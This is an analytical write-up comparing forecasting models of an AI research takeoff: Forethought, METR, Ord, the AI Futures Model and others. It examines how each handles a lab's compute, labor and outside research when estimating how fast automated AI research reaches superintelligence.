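The project has published some evidence of how much compute growth affects its results. The new model's median date for a superhuman coder is December 2031, almost five years later than the old model's. Slower growth in the leader's compute and staff accounts for about one year of the delay, and including experiment compute as a limit accounts for about another. A correction in January 2026 also moved the date slightly later and slowed the takeoff a little.

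Compute growth has a larger effect on the takeoff itself. A commenter noticed that changing an assumption about progress before the takeoff lengthened the takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four. A modeler tested this by delaying full coding automation to around 2040 in different ways, and each time superintelligence arrived about four years after the automation. He concluded that a later takeoff is slower mainly because the lab's compute is growing more slowly by then, though his way of modeling coding automation might also contribute.

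Kokotajlo is not sure that later takeoffs would be slower. By 2040 the leader would have accumulated a vast number of chips, and part of him thinks the first AI able to automate research would then improve extremely fast. The disagreement is about whether the number of chips at the start matters more than how quickly new ones arrive. In a takeoff of a few months, the number at the start clearly matters more.

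In METR's simplified version, the relative importance of labor and compute has only a modest effect on when AI automates 99% of AI research, because both grow quickly. Faster automation leaves less compute for each human or AI coder. In simulations that reach 99% around 2030, each coder has much less compute than today, while in those that take until 2035, each has about the same amount. Kwa considers his version useful for predicting when automation will arrive, but not the takeoff that follows, because it doesn't treat research taste separately.

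With the AI Futures Model's own settings, full coding automation leads to superintelligence within a year in 26% of Lifland's simulations and within three years in 43%. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his overall forecast, partly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production. Kwa reports that the median simulation takes about five years. Lifland and Kokotajlo have shorter medians, of 2 and 1.5 years, because of their judgments about what the model omits.

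The model also omits research at other labs, which has no term in the equations in Kwa's summary. Its starting pace comes from observed software progress, much of which reached the leader from outside. In the model, automating the leader's research therefore implicitly speeds up the outside research too. In the earlier example, where 82% of a lab's progress had come from outside, this mistake raised the speed-up from 2.6-fold to 5.6-fold.

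The mistake may matter more for the new model than for the original scenario. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says Kokotajlo doesn't expect any company to lead by as much as OpenBrain, the fictional lab in AI 2027, and a leader can learn more from rivals that are close behind.

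## Takeoff models that hold compute fixed or track only its growth

Some takeoff models don't include the number of chips. They start from the recent pace of software progress and estimate how much automation would multiply it, so a lab's share of world compute isn't in their equations. The share still affects the forecast through the data, because the modeller has to choose whose progress to use as the recent pace and decide whose researchers and chips produced it. In one informal estimate, switching from one company's compute growth to the world's makes the takeoff accelerate instead of fade.

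### How compute drops out

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows the step most plainly. He uses the earlier growth equation with AI labor as its only input. With C as the compute devoted to AI research, this gives

**dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)**

If efficiency rises much faster than compute, C is nearly constant, and Ord merges δ · C^λ into a single constant, k. That leaves **dA/dt = k · A^r**, with no compute in it. (Ord's r is 1+λ−β and not λ/β, but both exceed 1 in the same cases.)

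A lab with fewer chips has a smaller k. Ord calculates the time needed to reach any software level by adding up the time spent at each level below it. Cutting k to a third, as an 11% share does when λ is 0.5, therefore triples the time needed to reach any level. This holds whatever formula links the pace of progress to the software level.

Ord's main argument qualifies this by showing that progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time, the time for one pass through the feedback loop, shrinks toward zero. If part of the loop took three months however many chips a lab had, a pooled developer couldn't shorten it either, and its advantage over a single lab would be smaller than we would estimate from k.

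Nobody has measured k for a single lab, so modellers infer it from published estimates of software progress, which cover many labs. If they knew one lab's k, they could set that lab's compute to 1 without losing anything.

### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models progress from the day a developer fully automates its research, holding the developer's compute constant. The results depend mainly on three parameters.

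| Parameter | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates | 11 years |

The simulation advances one software doubling at a time. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r−1)) times as long as the one before, where p is λ times the weight on labor and has a median of 0.3. At the median values, the second doubling takes 97% as long as the first. The returns then fall steadily, reaching zero at the limits of software. So in a typical run, most of the speed-up comes on the first day, and the pace changes fairly little over the next year.

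Forethought ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges.

| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total progress at the recent pace, which Forethought attributes half to software and half to growing compute. Three years of total progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software improvement at that pace. If software improved steadily at eight times the recent pace, one year would bring eight years' worth of software improvement, or four years of total progress.

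### Whose speed-up, and whose pace

The eightfold speed-up implicitly assumes one lab's compute. Forethought defines full automation as 30 AI systems per human researcher, each working at 30 times human speed, which gives a company 900 times as much labor with the same compute for experiments. Forethought estimated the effect of this extra labor in several ways.

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
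|---|---|
| Five AI researchers estimate the total effect | 10 times |
| The same researchers estimate each source of speed-up separately | 28 times |
| AI 2027's survey about working with less compute | 21 times |
| AI 2027's list of separate gains | 5 times for a superhuman coder, 417 for a superhuman researcher |
| The growth equation | 15 times |

Its median is lower because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. None of the methods uses the world's stock of chips as an input.

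One lab could probably run the workforce this requires. In Forethought's example, 30,000 AI systems running at 30 times human speed could do as much thinking as 900,000 people. By the central estimate of Chan and colleagues, a tenth of OpenAI's research compute could run a larger workforce than that. But if expert-level systems needed 100 times as much compute as today's models, the same compute could run only about 20,000 AI researchers. That is 20 for each of the 1,000 human researchers implied by Forethought's example, and with p at 0.3 it would speed up research only about 2.5-fold.

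The pace of progress that Forethought multiplies by eight is the whole field's, not one lab's. Forethought starts with Epoch AI's estimate that the training efficiency of AI models doubles every eight or nine months. It shortens this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run, and then to three because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers. The estimate of returns also comes from a whole field, computer vision.

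Automating research inside a lab wouldn't speed up the part of that past progress that came from outside it. With λ at 0.6, an eightfold speed-up requires 32 times as much research input. If the lab had produced half of its past progress itself, and outside research continued at its old rate, the speed-up would be 5.4-fold. If it had produced only 12%, the lowest figure implied by the evidence on shared progress, the speed-up would be 2.5-fold. At a steady pace, these speed-ups would give 2.7 and 1.3 years of total progress in a year, both short of the three-year mark. The 60% is therefore probably too high, unless the researchers surveyed had already allowed for outside work.

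One parameter, the distance to the limits of software, does depend on an absolute amount of compute. To estimate it, Forethought assumes that the developer trains its first fully automated researcher with 10²⁸ operations, about 10,000 times its estimate for a human brain's lifetime of learning. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 would need about 12 weeks for that training run, at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed. A lab that could use only a tenth as much compute would need software ten times as efficient to train the same AI, so its takeoff would start later and one order of magnitude closer to the limits.

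### The missing growth in compute

Forethought acknowledges that holding compute constant is "obviously a conservative assumption". The AI Futures Project says one advantage of its own model over Forethought's is that it can include growth in a developer's compute.

A reader of Forethought's paper raised the same objection, that compute would probably grow two- to fourfold a year during the takeoff. One of the modellers replied that this growth would directly add about half a year of progress to each year, and perhaps a full year once the extra chips also sped up software research. The reader expected a much larger effect, with progress nearly proportional to compute. The modeller agreed that the takeoff would go faster, but thought it wouldn't go much further, because progress slows anyway once r falls below 1.

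The growth equation suggests a larger effect than the modeller first estimated. A steady eightfold pace gives four years of progress in a year. At that pace, with λ still at 0.6, software alone gives about 6.2 years of progress if the lab's compute quadruples during the year, and about 5.7 if it triples, like the world's. Leaving out compute growth therefore changes the result considerably, while using the world's growth instead of the lab's changes it much less.

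Forethought also has a "gradual boost" variant, in which compute grows 4,096-fold over five years as AI takes over research. This variant gives a 59% chance of at least three years of progress in one year and a 32% chance of at least ten. Forethought thinks the chance of at least ten years of progress rose mainly because the variant also uses more optimistic values for r and the limits of software.

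No single lab could easily match that growth in compute. If a lab's research compute started at 5.5% of the world's AI compute and the world's stock tripled every year, the lab would need about 93% of that stock for research by the end. A model that doesn't include the world total would not show this limit.

### METR's simpler model

METR's simplified version of the AI Futures Model, by Thomas Kwa, includes growth in compute but no starting amount. With A as the software level again, its main equation is

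**dA/dt = (L ÷ (1−f))^a · C^c · A^(1−β)**

L is human labor, C is compute, and a and c are their respective exponents. The fraction of research tasks that AI can do, f, rises with C · A but never reaches 1. Humans do only the remaining tasks, so automating 99% of all tasks gives each remaining one 100 times as much human labor.

Kwa sets the starting point directly by assuming that in January 2026 software was improving fivefold a year and AI could already do 25% to 50% of research tasks. If a modeller multiplied compute (C) by ten throughout and refitted the constants to the same starting point, the forecast would not change.

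Growth in C does affect the forecast. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and human labor doubles each year until 2029, but he doesn't say whose compute or labor this is. That compute growth rate matches the latest growth in the world's 8-bit compute, so it could describe the world or a lab with a constant share. If compute instead grew fourfold a year, like OpenAI's, research output after three years would be 2.4 times as high as with 2.6-fold growth, using values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, where c is about 0.69.

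Growth in compute also raises research output much more than automation does. In most of Kwa's simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. With the same middle values, growing compute contributes a factor of more than 100, and 99% automation contributes a factor of about 2.6. The model can't produce faster-than-exponential growth unless its inputs grow that fast too, so it can't represent an accelerating software-only takeoff.

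### One company's growth rates

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a rougher estimate that uses only annual growth rates. He asks what would happen if a company's employees worked twice as fast. He estimates that the hardware for language-model research grows fourfold a year and the quality-adjusted number of researchers twofold. Because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work, he counts the doubling of researchers as a 1.6-fold gain. Software for language models improves three- to fourfold a year.

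To weigh the inputs, Greenblatt drew partly on poll questions about how well researchers would work with less compute. He guessed that a tenth of the compute would make them 2.5 times slower, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labor 0.6. His first calculation contained an error, which he acknowledged when another researcher pointed it out. The corrected version uses the same method as Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, then multiplies by the weight on labor:

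**0.6 × ln 3.5 ÷ (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.90**

Progress accelerates if the result is above 1. The last row below replaces the fourfold growth in hardware with the world's threefold growth.

| Growth of hardware | Growth of software | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year | 3.5 times a year | 0.90 |
| 4 times a year | 4 times a year | 0.99 |
| 3 times a year | 3.5 times a year | 1.04 |

As with Ho and Whitfill's estimate, a lab's level of compute has no effect on the result, but growth in its share lowers it.

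The results depend even more on a second guess, about how much the output of AI labor rises when training efficiency doubles. Greenblatt first assumed that output would slightly more than double, but later thought it would quadruple, partly because of Davidson's arguments. That change doubles every result in the table, so all of them would be well above 1. He estimated a roughly even chance that a software-only takeoff is feasible.

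### Feedback loops below the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues reach their verdict, that feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, by multiplying three quantities:

**return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of software > 1**

They calculate the return to research by dividing software's growth rate by that of research effort. They put both at threefold a year, so the return is 1. The third quantity is about 6.5 when they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which gives their 15% threshold.

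Almost no direct evidence exists for how much each point of model capability raises productivity. Cunningham and colleagues get their figure of 9% per point by spreading a fourfold productivity gain, reported by Anthropic's engineers, over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high.

These numbers describe different groups. The labor growth is for staff at leading labs, the growth in experiment compute is for the world's chips, and the software growth comes from published studies of language models. The productivity gain is for Anthropic alone. Changing one input at a time shows how much mixing these groups affects the result.

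| Change to the calculation | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Experiment compute grows fourfold a year, like OpenAI's | 18% |
| Software improves 3.5-fold a year | 13% |
| Software improves tenfold a year | 7% |

The 18% threshold uses Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds for compute. Both of the faster software rates come from estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite for the whole process of making a model, while their threefold rate covers only the main training run. At the tenfold rate, the threshold would fall below 9%, and the feedback loops might already be strong enough. The result depends more on how fast software is improving than on whose chips are counted. In its note on the paper, METR describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

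Their extended model also lets income from better AI buy more compute, and the income can be a country's GDP or a single firm's revenue. They assume a firm can buy more chips without raising the price much. That is reasonable for a small developer but doubtful for the largest, whose demand has probably already pushed up GPU rental prices.

### The models compared

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce from one developer's compute, but they base the speed of the takeoff on field-wide research and today's pace. The size of the workforce therefore has no effect on their timetable.

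In the table, "past progress" is the software progress that sets a model's starting pace or its returns to research.

| Model | Whose compute | Whose labor | Whose past progress | Outside research included? | Do the authors state whose compute it is? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | The world's | The world's | The whole field's | Yes, all of it | Not stated that labs are pooled |
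| *GATE* | The world's | Not separated from research spending | The world's | Yes, all of it | Yes |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | The world's | All AI systems | The whole field's | Yes, all of it | Yes |
| AI 2027 | The leading company's | The leading company's | Judgments of how long humans would take | Not stated | Yes |
| AI Futures Project's model | The leading project's | The leading project's | Observed progress, partly from outside | No separate term | Yes |
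| Ord | Not stated | AI systems only | None used | No | Not stated |
| Forethought | One developer's, held constant | One developer's | The whole field's | Only within past progress | Yes |
| METR's simpler model | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Greenblatt's estimate | A company's, by implication | A company's, by implication | Language models in general | Only within past progress | Not stated |
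| Cunningham and colleagues | The world's, as a growth rate | Leading labs' staff | Language models in general | Only within past progress | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | One developer's, for the workforce only | One developer's AI systems | The whole field's | Only within past progress | Yes, for the workforce |
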